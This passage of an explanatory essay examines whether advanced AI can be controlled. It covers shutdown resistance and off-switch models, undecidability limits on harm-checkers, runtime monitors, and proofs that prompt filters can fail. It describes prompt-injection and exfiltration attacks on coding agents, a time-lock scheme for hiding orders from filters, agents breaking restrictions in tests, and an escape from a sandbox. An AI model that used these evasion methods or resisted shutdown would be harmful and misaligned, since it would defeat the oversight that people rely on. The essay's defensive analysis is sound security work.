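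There are also reasons to expect the risk of failure to rise. Each new generation of systems may be more capable than the last, and Yampolskiy predicts that AI failures will become more frequent and more serious as capability grows. The risk also grows with the number of systems. If 1,000 organisations each ran a system with an independent 0.1% annual chance of causing a final failure, the chance of at least one such failure in a single year would be about 63%. People may also relax their precautions after a long run without accidents.

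No superintelligence exists, so nobody has measured any of these probabilities for one, and the calculation can't show which row of the table is closest to the truth. It does show that an argument that failure is certain needs a premise about how risk changes over time, and that the existence of bugs does not establish that premise.

### Would a capable system resist being stopped?

The claim that capable agents will resist being stopped is a better candidate for that premise. If a superintelligence, unlike a dam, looked for weak points in its own safeguards, those safeguards would have to withstand more with every increase in its capability.

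The usual reason to expect resistance is instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) lists staying in existence, gaining resources and information, and keeping one's options open among the commonly proposed examples. An agent can aim to stay in existence without fearing death. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. The coding agent can't finish moving the payment module if someone stops the program halfway through.

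Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks that people draw far too much from this idea. He separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents will therefore pursue power, and, most strongly, that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Anyone predicting a catastrophe has to show that AI agents would lack any comparable restraint.

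Several researchers have tried to prove the point mathematically. Thorstad examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who model an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each. Shutdown is a single state the agent cannot leave, while staying on gives it access to many others. Across every possible rearrangement of the rewards among the states, staying on is the best choice at least as often as shutting down. So an agent with randomly assigned goals would tend to avoid shutdown.

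Thorstad objects that real agents do not have randomly assigned goals, and that counting the shuffles is little help in predicting what a trained system will do. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most agents would choose to go there. He argues that anyone who finds this absurd should also doubt what the theorem implies about shutdown, and that if it is not absurd, developers could make agents safe by offering them Dreamland.

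Tarsney defends part of the instrumental convergence thesis. Using a more general model, he shows that power is useful for most possible goals, but that an agent's options often cannot be ranked by power without knowing something about its goals. The thesis may therefore predict little about everyday choices. It is more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which are the agents that worry Yampolskiy.

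Current models' statements about their values are weak evidence of how they will act. When Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused on moral grounds, which suggests that it understood the moral problem. But the agents that broke restrictions in the ControlBench tests had often acknowledged those restrictions first.

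### The off-switch game

Even if some agents have a reason to resist shutdown, perhaps developers could build others with a reason to accept it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed how this could work in a simple model with one person and one machine. The machine aims to do what is best for the person but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch; switch itself off; or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

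Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Being switched off is worth 0.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a person who judges correctly is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a rational person is never worse for the machine than the alternatives, because the person's decision gives the machine information it lacks. Deferring is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

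The advantage of deferring to a person disappears if the machine is certain of the action's value. If that value is +10, the machine gets 10 whether it acts or defers to a person who never errs, so it gains nothing by preserving the off switch. If the person would wrongly stop it one time in ten, deferring yields only 9 on average, and the machine does better by disabling the switch.

Human error matters even when the machine is uncertain. Suppose the person is equally likely to misjudge good and bad actions. With the payoffs above, the machine should defer only if it estimates that the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. A machine that is 60% confident in its action should defer if the person errs less than 40% of the time. At 90% confidence, the person must err less than 10% of the time, and at 99%, less than 1%.

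This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use the result to control a superintelligence, which would presumably be wrong less often than its supervisors. One hopeful reply is that people know their own wishes unusually well, so their judgement could stay valuable even if they were worse at everything else. That is plausible for choosing a holiday, but much less so for approving a long technical plan whose consequences only the machine can foresee.

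Sometimes deferring would also be a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off. Designers also cannot simply make a machine as uncertain as possible, because it would then be safe to switch off but not very useful.

Later work has found more ways for the result to fail. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, describes a machine, Rob, deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so it is 90% sure that she would want it. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 40.5. The gain from asking is so small that if Rob misheard her answer in slightly more than 1% of cases, it would do better not to ask. Neth also points out that the result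 assumes a machine that always values new information, whereas one designed to be especially cautious about worst cases may sometimes prefer not to learn.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to cases where the person and the machine each see only part of the situation. It finds that the machine can then have new reasons to disable its switch, even if the person is perfectly rational. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) drops the assumption that the machine is trying to help. He proves that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to stop someone from pressing the shutdown button, or get someone to press it, even when they must give something up to do so.

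So the premise about resistance holds for some agents but not others. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the argument for resistance applies to an agent that treats its goal as settled and sees human intervention only as interference, but not to one that is uncertain of its goal and correctly regards people as the source of it. Developers do not yet know how to guarantee that training will produce the second kind of agent. Neth notes that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to the decision rules that the game assumes.

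### Guarantees and particular systems

The argument is still a good one against guarantees of control. Nobody has shown how to guarantee that people could control a superintelligence for a century, let alone forever, and a developer that promised this would be claiming more than it could know. Yampolskiy puts the burden of proof on people who say the problem is solvable, which is reasonable to ask of anyone who proposes to build such a system. But a lack of proof that the problem is solvable does not establish his further claim that no safe design for a superintelligence exists.

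The argument is weaker when applied to a particular system, because it then depends on that system's details. A company can run a fixed version of its coding agent, restore the code from a backup after most mistakes and employ engineers who can judge the agent's work. People would have none of these advantages with a superintelligence that rewrites itself, produces plans nobody can assess and could do irreversible damage. Many future systems will fall between these two cases, and nobody can tell in advance from the general argument which of them people could control.

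Yampolskiy himself suggests exploring collections of powerful but narrow AI systems, which would be easier to control individually. He also writes that people can make AI "safer in proportion to our efforts", which is hard to reconcile with his rejection of partial safety. Reducing a constant yearly risk from 1% to 0.1% would raise the chance of getting through a century from about 37% to about 90%, which would be a large benefit, though not a guarantee.

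## What the undecidability theorems show

Yampolskiy and others also rely on theorems from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems computers can solve at all. The main theorems are old and well established, but people disagree about how much they imply for real machines.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever. It is easy to tell which will happen when a program prints a greeting once or repeats it endlessly. It is much harder for a program that tries combinations of whole numbers until it finds a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove that this program would run forever.

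The halting problem is the task of writing one program that can determine, correctly and in a finite time, whether any given program would eventually halt on any given input. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no such program can exist, which makes the problem undecidable.

To prove that no perfect halting checker can exist, suppose someone has written one. A programmer could build it into a new program, Contrary, which reads the text of any program and uses the checker to find out whether that program would halt when given its own text as input. Contrary loops forever if the answer is yes and halts if the answer is no. When Contrary is given its own text, it loops if the checker predicts that it will halt, and halts if the checker predicts that it will loop. The checker is wrong in both cases, so it was not perfect.

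This leaves room for checkers that are right about many programs. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss a related puzzle about "busy beavers", the simple machines that write the most symbols before halting, among all machines with the same number of internal states. No algorithm can identify them for every number of states. When the paper appeared in 2021, even the five-state case was open. The best candidate ran for 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had proved that about 40 other machines never halt. In 2024 an online collaboration proved that the candidate was the five-state busy beaver. People can sometimes settle a particular case of an undecidable problem, though this one took decades.

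In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the undecidability of halting to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as whether a program accepts exactly one password or ever reveals a customer's card number. No algorithm can decide such a property for all programs. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text. A computer can easily check, for example, whether a program has fewer than 100 lines.

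### Why no perfect harm-checker exists

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI. They imagine a function called Harm that correctly determines whether running a given program on a given input would harm people. For a superintelligence, the input is the state of the world. If Harm existed, people could easily contain the system by running it only when Harm returned "no". Alfonseca and colleagues prove that Harm cannot exist.

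1. Take any program T and any input I. Nobody knows whether T halts on I.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then, if T ever finishes, carries out an explicitly harmful action called HarmHumans.
3. Running T on I hurts nobody by itself, because it is a calculation isolated from the outside world. So HaltHarm causes harm if T halts, and otherwise it doesn't.
4. Give HaltHarm to Harm. If the answer is "harmful", T halts. If the answer is "harmless", T runs forever.
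5. Harm has now solved the halting problem for an arbitrary program. Since that is impossible, there is no such function as Harm.

The coding agent could produce something similar by accident or under an attacker's influence, such as an edit that puts a long calculation before a line that wipes the customer database. No checker can tell, for every possible calculation, whether the computer will ever reach that line. But an engineer reviewing the edit would see the line and delete it without needing to know whether it would ever run.

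So far the proof is about all possible programs, few of which are at all intelligent. Alfonseca and colleagues connect it to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any program on any input, and that at least one harmful operation is available to it.

Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk dispute this in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They point out that a person with pencil and paper could in principle work through any program, but people choose which calculations to do, and for reasons. Developers could likewise build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. They also compare the theorem to the mathematical result that no procedure can prove or refute every statement, even though particular statements, such as Pythagoras' theorem, can be proved. They accept that a complex AI may still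 be very hard to predict in practice.

The objection is logically correct, but it is less reassuring for agents, because a coding agent constantly writes and runs new programs and downloads others from strangers. The other half of the assumption is easier to challenge. If the agent's sandbox has no connection to the customer database, no program the agent runs there can wipe the database.

Alfonseca and colleagues claim less than some of their readers do. They accept that approximate checkers are possible, with an error rate that is arbitrarily small but never zero. They also observe that people use phone apps even though nobody can prove that opening one won't set off a chain of events ending in nuclear war, but they doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. The Max Planck Society went well beyond this when it announced in a headline that people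 would not be able to control superintelligent machines. Haider also treats the theorem as ruling out complete control, but recommends approximate safeguards and monitoring, which the theorem does not rule out.

### Fifty years of undecidable security problems

Undecidability results have been known in ordinary computer security since 1976, when *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman) examined the rules by which people share files. The paper represents a system as a grid with a row for each user or program and a column for each file. The cells hold rights, such as permission to read. In one example, Sam creates two files, Code and Data, and lets Joe run the first and read the second. Before sharing anything, Sam might want to know whether some later series of commands could pass either right on to someone he doesn't trust.

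No algorithm can decide for every system whether a right can leak. Harrison and colleagues proved this by making the grid of rights simulate a computer. They used rights as the symbols in its memory and wrote sharing commands that imitate its steps, so that one particular right leaks exactly when the program reaches its final state. An algorithm that could always predict leaks could therefore decide whether any program halts, which no algorithm can do.

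Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman added that the result "should not dampen the spirits" of people verifying operating systems, who would just have to work on restricted or individual cases. Their own restricted case, in which each command makes only one change to the grid, was too simple to be realistic, since even creating a file in their model of Unix takes two changes. (Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found two errors in the original paper, one of them in a proof about this simple case.) But according to *Foundational Results*, a chapter of a security textbook, another group presented a system in the same year as the original paper, and a program can decide whether that system is secure in time proportional to its size.

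Fred Cohen published a similar result about computer viruses in 1987. The version of the proof in *Cure of Computer Viruses* uses the same construction as Contrary. A program runs a supposedly perfect virus detector on itself. If the detector classifies it as a virus, the program infects nothing, and so isn't one. If the detector clears it, the program spreads, and so is one.

Computers can be secured despite these theorems, because security doesn't require a perfect answer about every program. Antivirus software mostly looks for patterns from known viruses, so it misses some new ones and needs frequent updates. A cautious administrator can allow only approved programs to run, which keeps out most viruses but also blocks some useful software. Evans (2017) concludes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless", and that people have to redefine the problem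 and seek solutions that work well in practice.

The precedent is encouraging, but virus writers are human and most of their victims recover. An AI more capable than its overseers might search for programs that a checker gets wrong. A low error rate on ordinary programs would then be a poor guide to how often the checker fails.

### Building systems that people can check

A developer can start with components already proved to have a desired property, instead of asking whether an arbitrary program is safe. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes taking a finite set of such components and combining them only in ways that preserve the property. This method can produce an unlimited number of AI systems with the property, although no algorithm can identify every other system that has it.

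They also want every AI system to have a guaranteed stopping point. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), explains why. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of arithmetic on an input of fixed size, so it always halts. In principle, people could check its output for every possible input, but this would take far too long, since even a 1,000-bit input, about two lines of text, has some 10³⁰¹ possibilities. If the network always halts, though, people can also add a judge, a program that replaces any unacceptable output with a harmless default. The combined system then always satisfies the judge.

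A simple example is a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. After training, it might still be able to output an impossible probability, such as 1.3. A final step that forces every output into the range from 0 to 1 prevents this, and one can be sure of that without understanding the network. Writing a judge for "acceptable code" or "good advice" is much harder, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty.

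The software running a language model cuts off each reply at a maximum length, but an agent may still never halt, because the software can keep requesting replies. Limiting the number of requests solves this, provided that the limit also covers any programs the agent has started. The company could, for instance, end each of the coding agent's jobs after 500 requests. Melo and colleagues stress that halting only makes alignment a question that a computer could answer in principle, and does not make a system aligned.

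A real computer has finite memory and therefore finitely many states, so someone could in principle check them all despite the theorems. But one megabit of memory, far less than a phone has, allows about 2^1,000,000 states. Melo and colleagues note that checking one finite computer exhaustively would take a much bigger one, whose own behaviour would then need checking. They want designers to choose limits small enough for a check to finish.

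Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that this guarantee covers only one fixed system, whereas a general AI that rewrites itself could become any of countless others. He cites Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can determine, for every logical statement, whether it holds in all finite structures. Even for a single finite system, he argues, verification is in the worst case as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and no known method solves all such problems quickly. He also applies Rice's theorem to changes in programs, proving that no algorithm can decide, for every self-modifying system, whether a certified property will survive the next modification.

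He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have its safety certified to last. That seems too strong. Suppose a company retrains its cat-recognition network every night but keeps the final step that forces outputs into the range from 0 to 1. However much the system's behaviour changes, its outputs will stay in that range as long as the network cannot alter that step. But nobody has shown that the guarantees people most want from a superintelligence would last in the same way.

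### Refusing whatever a checker cannot verify

Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as stopping a system whenever it would do harm and letting it act otherwise. A real checker doesn't have to decide every case. It can answer "not sure", in which case the company doesn't let the system act.

Harrison and colleagues give an example from programming languages. A language's grammar is ambiguous if it allows two readings of the same line of code, and no algorithm can decide for every grammar whether it is ambiguous. Designers can instead use a standard test called LR(k). A grammar that passes is unambiguous, but one that fails may or may not be. Relying on the test limits designers very little, because most programming languages have grammars that pass.

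The same approach works for some properties of programs. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) describes proof-carrying code, in which a program arrives with a proof that it obeys a stated policy, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. Checking a proof is routine, even though finding one can be very hard. The company could require the coding agent to prove that each edit never writes card numbers to a log. The agent might fail to prove this about a good edit and have to write the edit more simply.

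Blocking every edit that can't be verified makes the agent less useful. Suppose that 990 of its next 1,000 edits are harmless and the checker can verify 800 of those. The company avoids the ten harmful edits but also loses 190 harmless ones. It might readily accept that loss for the payment module, but probably not for the colour of a button. Alfonseca and colleagues expect the loss to be too great for a superintelligence, since people would want its help with problems such as epidemics and poverty, which don't fit the narrow classes of programs that verification can handle. They may be right about plans for ending poverty, but a superintelligence could also produce many things that people can verify, such as mathematical proofs, and nobody knows how much of its value would lie in those.

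### Blocking actions without predicting them

Schneider mainly studies monitors, which control a program without having to predict its behavior. A monitor watches a program as it runs and stops it just before it breaks a rule. Firewalls and most operating system protections work this way. Schneider worked out which policies a monitor can enforce based only on what the program has done so far and what it is about to do.

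He answers that the policy must be a safety property, a technical term for a rule that some "bad thing" never happens. Whether a run of the program is acceptable must depend on that run alone, and every violation must become final at some definite step, after which nothing the program does can repair it. More precisely, let Γ be the set of acceptable runs. Γ is a safety property if, for every run σ outside Γ, there is a number i such that every run that begins with the first i steps of σ is also outside Γ.

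One such policy for the coding agent is that, once it has opened the file of access keys, it may send nothing outside the company. The monitor has to remember only one fact, which is whether the agent has opened that file. It would handle a day's work like this:

| The agent's request | Has it opened the keys? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Download the encryption library | No | Allow |
| Edit the payment module | No | Allow |
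| Open the file of access keys | No | Allow, and remember |
| Email a summary to a colleague | Yes | Allow |
| Email a bug report to the library's maintainer | Yes | Refuse |

The monitor blocks the bug report, which may be harmless, because it has no information about the report's contents or the agent's reason for sending it. The same block would stop an agent that was following an attacker's hidden instructions.

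Schneider warns that the rule's definition of sending must cover every way a system can send a message, and that there may be many, some of them buried deep inside the system. The attack on Claude Code that used ping succeeded through such a gap. The reference monitor, the component that checks every requested action, must also be able to stop the agent, and the agent must have no way to alter the monitor. These conditions are demanding, but none of them requires solving the halting problem. A monitor could even make HaltHarm safe by letting T run without a time limit and refusing HarmHumans if the program ever reached it.

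"Do no harm" fits the definition of a safety property in one sense, since later good behaviour does not undo a harm, but it is harder to enforce. A monitor can recognise HarmHumans by its name, but most harmful actions have no such name. An edit that wrongly rounds some customers' payments looks much like any other edit, and stopping the agent after customers lose money next month will not help them. To refuse the edit in time, the monitor would have to predict its consequences, which is what the impossible harm-checker was supposed to do. Schneider gives a neater example, a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property, but a monitor cannot enforce it because it cannot stop time from passing.

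If harm includes harm by neglect, the policy is not a safety property. An agent that has failed to report a dangerous fault could still report it later, so no step makes the violation final. Information leaks are a separate problem because detecting them depends partly on knowing what the agent would have done if the secret had been different, and a monitor sees only the actual run. For example, an agent might encode an access key in its choice of variable names, and the monitor cannot see which names it would have chosen for a different key.

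A monitor can still enforce a stricter rule that implies the one people want. For example, if nothing leaves the sandbox, no key leaves it in the variable names. Schneider points out that, in the extreme, a policy that permits no runs satisfies every safety requirement but prevents the program from doing anything.

### Newer results on guardrails and filters

Recent papers have tried to prove limits on the safeguards around today's language models. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025), who works at NIST, argues that any set of guardrails, the rules and filters meant to block forbidden requests, will let some harmful prompts through. He adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, according to which any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

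The unprovable truths in his argument have the form "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n". For a large enough n, no reliable checker can prove a statement of this form, even though it is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. But such a statement concerns how briefly a program could describe a prompt, and has nothing to do with whether the prompt is harmful. Suppose a policy forbids every prompt that contains the word "bomb". A very simple filter enforces this policy perfectly, and Vassilev's theorem still applies to it. So the theorem does not establish that guardrails must fail. (The policy is a bad one, since people can ask about bombs without using the word, but that is a separate problem.)

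Vassilev also gives a version of the theorem for real models, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. The possible prompts are then finite in number, but there are far too many for anyone to test them all. He recommends that defenders keep searching for new attacks and updating their policies, which is sensible advice whether or not the theorem supports it.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) make a stronger argument in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They consider a filter that reads each prompt before a language model receives it. The filter has much less computing power than the model, as it would in practice, because a company that trusted an equally powerful filter could use it in place of the model. They prove that for some models, no such filter can work.

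Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which someone can create quickly but nobody else can solve without a long calculation. A toy version starts with 2 and squares it ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 77 each time, which gives 16. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, but someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can replace 1,024 with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. That remainder is 4, so they get 2⁴ = 16 immediately. Real puzzles use numbers too large for anyone to factor and far more squarings.

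An attack on the coding agent would then go as follows.

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request, such as "email the access keys to this address", so that only the solution to a puzzle will unlock it.
2. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits. The attacker writes an innocent-looking prompt and uses these bits to choose between equally natural wordings.
3. The filter has too little time to solve the puzzle, so it cannot distinguish this prompt from ordinary ones.
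4. The model works back from the wording to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it.

Refusing suspicious prompts does not help here, because the attacks look no more suspicious than the innocent prompts. A filter that blocked 99% of these attacks would also block about 99% of the innocent prompts.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that the filter is considerably faster than the model and has no access to its internals, and that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide things in. Ball and colleagues also prove versions in which the model cooperates with the attacker through a secret or public key. Under the usual assumptions behind encryption, the attacker can then defeat any filter that runs in polynomial time, a standard mathematical definition of a practical computation. A large quantum computer would break the puzzle based on squaring, but cryptographers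 have designed other puzzles that may resist quantum attacks.

Filters that read the model's output have more information to work with. Ball and colleagues also let these filters run for longer than the model itself, but still prove that in some cases they cannot tell harmful outputs from safe ones. This result is more artificial, because the researchers construct the standard of harm as well as the model. An output counts as harmful if a puzzle hidden in it has a harmful solution. They also mention a more realistic case, a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain kinds of client. Another theorem covers filters that rewrite prompts instead of just rejecting them. It relies on watermarks, which are hidden patterns in text that survive the kind of editing the filter does.

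These theorems prove that bad cases exist, and the authors acknowledge that the models they use are contrived. No ordinary training process is known to produce a model that looks for encrypted orders in the wording of its prompts. Ball and colleagues answer that attacks which once seemed artificial have later caused real losses. In 2016, for example, someone stole more than $60 million through a flaw in contracts on the Ethereum network that had seemed purely theoretical. Such precedents are a good reason not to rely on filters alone, but they don't indicate how often filters will fail.

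The theorems also leave open what people could do by examining a model's internal workings, or by controlling its actions instead of its text. If the coding agent decrypts a hidden order to email the access keys, a monitor that blocks outside email after the agent opens the keys will still block the message, because it doesn't depend on interpreting the order. But if the hidden order is to put a subtle flaw in the payment module, the agent needs only its permission to edit code, which the company can't revoke without giving up the work it wanted the agent to do.

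## AI as an extension of known security problems

A monitor that blocks outside email does its job even if nobody knows why the agent wants to send a message. The extension view builds on this fact. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Security engineers have long built dependable systems out of parts they do not trust.
2. They can treat an AI model as one more untrusted part.
3. A model affects the world through requests that other software carries out.
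4. So that other software should enforce the limits, whether a bad request comes from an attacker, a mistake or some aim of the model's own.

Computer systems already limit the damage that untrusted or faulty software can do. Web browsers routinely run code from strangers, and operating systems keep a crashing game from also crashing a spreadsheet.

It is less clear that engineers can treat a model like a stranger's code, because they usually give untrusted code very little power. A script on a web page cannot read the files on the visitor's laptop, whereas a coding agent is worth paying for only if it can change the company's code. People also use what a model writes, so it can cause harm through bad work as well as by making forbidden requests.

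### Confinement and protection in the 1970s

The idea of guarding against the program itself is about as old as shared computers. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), the computer scientist Butler Lampson considered how someone could run a stranger's program on private data without the program leaking it. Ordinary permissions don't solve this, because the program has to read the data to do its job. Lampson listed several ways the data could leak. The program could write it to a file that the program's author can open, hide a few digits of it in the bill for its services, or vary its load on the machine so that another program could decode the data from the changes in speed.

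Isolating the program completely is the surest remedy, but few useful programs can work that way. Lampson therefore allowed a confined program to call other programs, provided that each was either trusted or also confined. For the coding agent, this means any sub-agent or test script it starts must be under the same limits.

The ping attack on Claude Code resembles the trick with the bill. Before a computer can ping a named machine, it looks up that machine's address in a public directory. The attacker had the agent put the stolen keys inside the name, so a routine look-up sent them out of the company.

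Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). These include granting least privilege, checking every access, refusing anything not explicitly permitted, and keeping the protective mechanism small enough to inspect. Another is that users should share as few mechanisms as possible, since anything shared can carry information from one user to another. The package service in the 2026 escape at OpenAI was a shared mechanism of this kind.

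Neither paper assumed that the untrusted program was benign, so their ideas carry over easily to AI agents. But an agent can try one approach, read the error message and try another, whereas someone had to write a 1970s attack in advance.

### An architecture that does not trust the model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* turns these ideas into a design for agents. A boundary separates the model and everything it reads from the trusted computing base, which consists of the parts that must work correctly for security to hold. Those parts include the host's operating system, the sandbox, the policy and the reference monitor. Most tools stay on the untrusted side with the model. An authorized user, administrator or application developer writes the policy, and nothing the agent reads can expand the permissions it grants.

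When a hidden instruction or a mistake leads the coding agent to request a forbidden email, the monitor blocks the request. Under the paper's definition, no security violation has occurred, because the action never took place.

The design rests on least privilege and four other principles.

- Tamper resistance protects the trusted parts from the untrusted ones. The coding agent must not be able to edit its own list of permissions.
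- Complete mediation means that the monitor checks every request, with no way round it.
- Secure information flow governs where information goes after the agent has properly obtained it. The agent may need a key to run a test, but that doesn't entitle it to put the key in an email.
- The "human weak link" principle tells designers to expect mistakes from people. Users approve requests they don't understand, administrators write loose policies and programmers leave bugs in the monitor.

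The researchers also assume that the model might attack the trusted parts themselves. This is a reason to keep those parts small and purpose-built, since every extra feature is another place where a capable model could look for weaknesses.

An alternative is to train the model to refuse bad requests. The researchers think this helps but do not want security to depend on it. Attackers repeatedly got past similar defences in image-recognition systems, and they still do so in language models with little extra effort. A second model acting as a guard has the same weakness, and attacks can fool both at once. The researchers favour designs that combine the two approaches. In one such system, CaMeL, a model writes a plan and an ordinary interpreter carries it out while enforcing the policy.

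Another advantage of an explicit policy is that removing actions from the set it permits never allows an action that was forbidden before. Retraining a model offers no such guarantee, because a model that has learned to resist one trick may become easier to fool with another. The advantage depends on the monitor enforcing the policy correctly and on somebody having written the right policy. A rule against sharing "sensitive" data needs a definition of "sensitive", and the researchers say that translating such wishes into enforceable rules is one of the unsolved problems.

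### Eleven attacks on agent products

To support their case, the researchers analyse eleven attacks on real products. Several are very simple. Sourcegraph's coding agent, Amp, could edit its own settings file, so hidden instructions could lead it to add malicious commands to the list that ran without approval. Another coding agent, Devin, had a tool for making a test server reachable from the internet. A malicious website got Devin to start a server containing its entire file system and then use the tool to make that server public.

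Other attacks are less direct. One attack on ChatGPT's Mac app planted instructions in the app's long-term memory. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker by loading an invisible image whose web address contained the text. Another attack, AI ClickFix, used a trick that had already worked on people. A web page told an agent to click a button, which secretly copied a command, and then to open a terminal and paste it.

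According to the paper's summary table, all eleven attacks broke secure information flow and six broke least privilege. Three got past complete mediation, two tampered with trusted parts and two exploited the human weak link. (An attack can count under several principles.)

This is good evidence that companies released agents without protections that have been standard for decades. The attack on Amp would have failed if the agent had been unable to write to its settings file, and making a file read-only requires no advance in AI. Devin's developer could fix its agent nearly as easily by restricting the tool to a few safe ports (the numbered entrances through which a computer accepts connections) and keeping that setting where the agent can't change it.

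The analysis is much weaker evidence of how many attacks the principles would prevent. It is nearly always possible to name a rule that would have stopped a past attack, but harder to write one beforehand that doesn't also stop the agent's work. Secure information flow is also so broad that almost any theft of data through an agent violates it. And the classification takes some judgement. The detailed discussion of the ChatGPT attack gives a lack of least privilege as a cause, but the summary table doesn't list it. The table also omits two principles named in the discussion of an attack on the code editor Cursor.

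The sample also has problems. Ten of the eleven attacks come from write-ups by one security researcher, J. Rehberger, whose blog is among the affiliations listed on the paper. That suggests expertise, but the cases are not a random selection. All eleven attacks also succeeded. The sample leaves out attacks that ordinary controls stopped, so nobody can use it to calculate a failure rate.

The researchers admit that some of their proposed defences are incomplete or have drawbacks. They would stop AI ClickFix by forbidding an agent to paste from a browser into a terminal without the user's consent, which would make the agent less useful and leave the user to judge which commands are safe. They say that building the right defence against an attack on Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, is still an open problem.

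A better test would give similar agents different controls, attack all of them and count the attacks that succeed. It would also measure how much useful work each agent could still do.

### Agent products tested as operating systems

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* provides part of that test. It concerns OpenClaw and similar assistants, which run on the user's machine with access to files, email and other accounts. They gain new abilities from "skills", which are instructions, sometimes with programs, that other people write and share.

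The researchers compare each part of an agent with part of an operating system. The software around the model corresponds to the kernel, which controls access to files and hardware. Tools correspond to system calls, the requests programs make to the kernel. The model corresponds to an untrusted user.

An operating system gives each running program its own area of memory, so that one program cannot read or alter another's data. The agents in the study instead put the results of every tool into the same text, which the model then reads, so a malicious weather tool can influence what the agent does next with a spreadsheet. None of the agents tried to isolate tools from one another, though the researchers think it feasible to give each tool only the data it needs. They are less hopeful about another standard protection, which stops a processor from running data as instructions, because nobody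 has a reliable equivalent for a model that reads both as ordinary language.

The team then tried sixteen attacks on four agents. Some came from a malicious skill and others from a person with permission to message the agent. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. The team monitored the operating system to verify effects such as changes to a protected file. Five of the attacks tested the sandbox, for example by trying to steal stored passwords or overwrite the agent's code.

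| Agent | Main design aim | Successful attacks, out of those applicable | Successful sandbox attacks, out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many features | 16 of 16 | 5 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a protective wrapper | 11 of 16 | 1 |
| Nanobot | A small, readable program | 7 of 15 | 0 |
| IronClaw | Security | 7 of 12 | 1 |

OpenClaw and NemoClaw are the most informative pair to compare, because NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a container and adds filters. Both used the same model in the main tests. The extra controls stopped four of the five sandbox attacks, as we would expect if AI security is an extension of known security problems. They were much less effective against the other attacks, ten of which still worked.

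Most of the remaining failures came from controls that were missing or badly built. All four agents let one user extract another user's data and would send messages to outsiders, because none had any protection against either. OpenClaw's tool for auditing skills looked for eval, a risky programming command, but missed it if the bracket was on the next line. These faults look fixable, but the study doesn't show that the repaired agents would withstand a determined attacker. The researchers say that an agent could resist all sixteen attacks and still be insecure.

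Most of the attacks still worked when the team tried IronClaw with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5, although some needed rewording and one failed with GPT-5.5. This supports the claim that the weaknesses lie largely in the software around the model.

### The coding agent's controls, adapted

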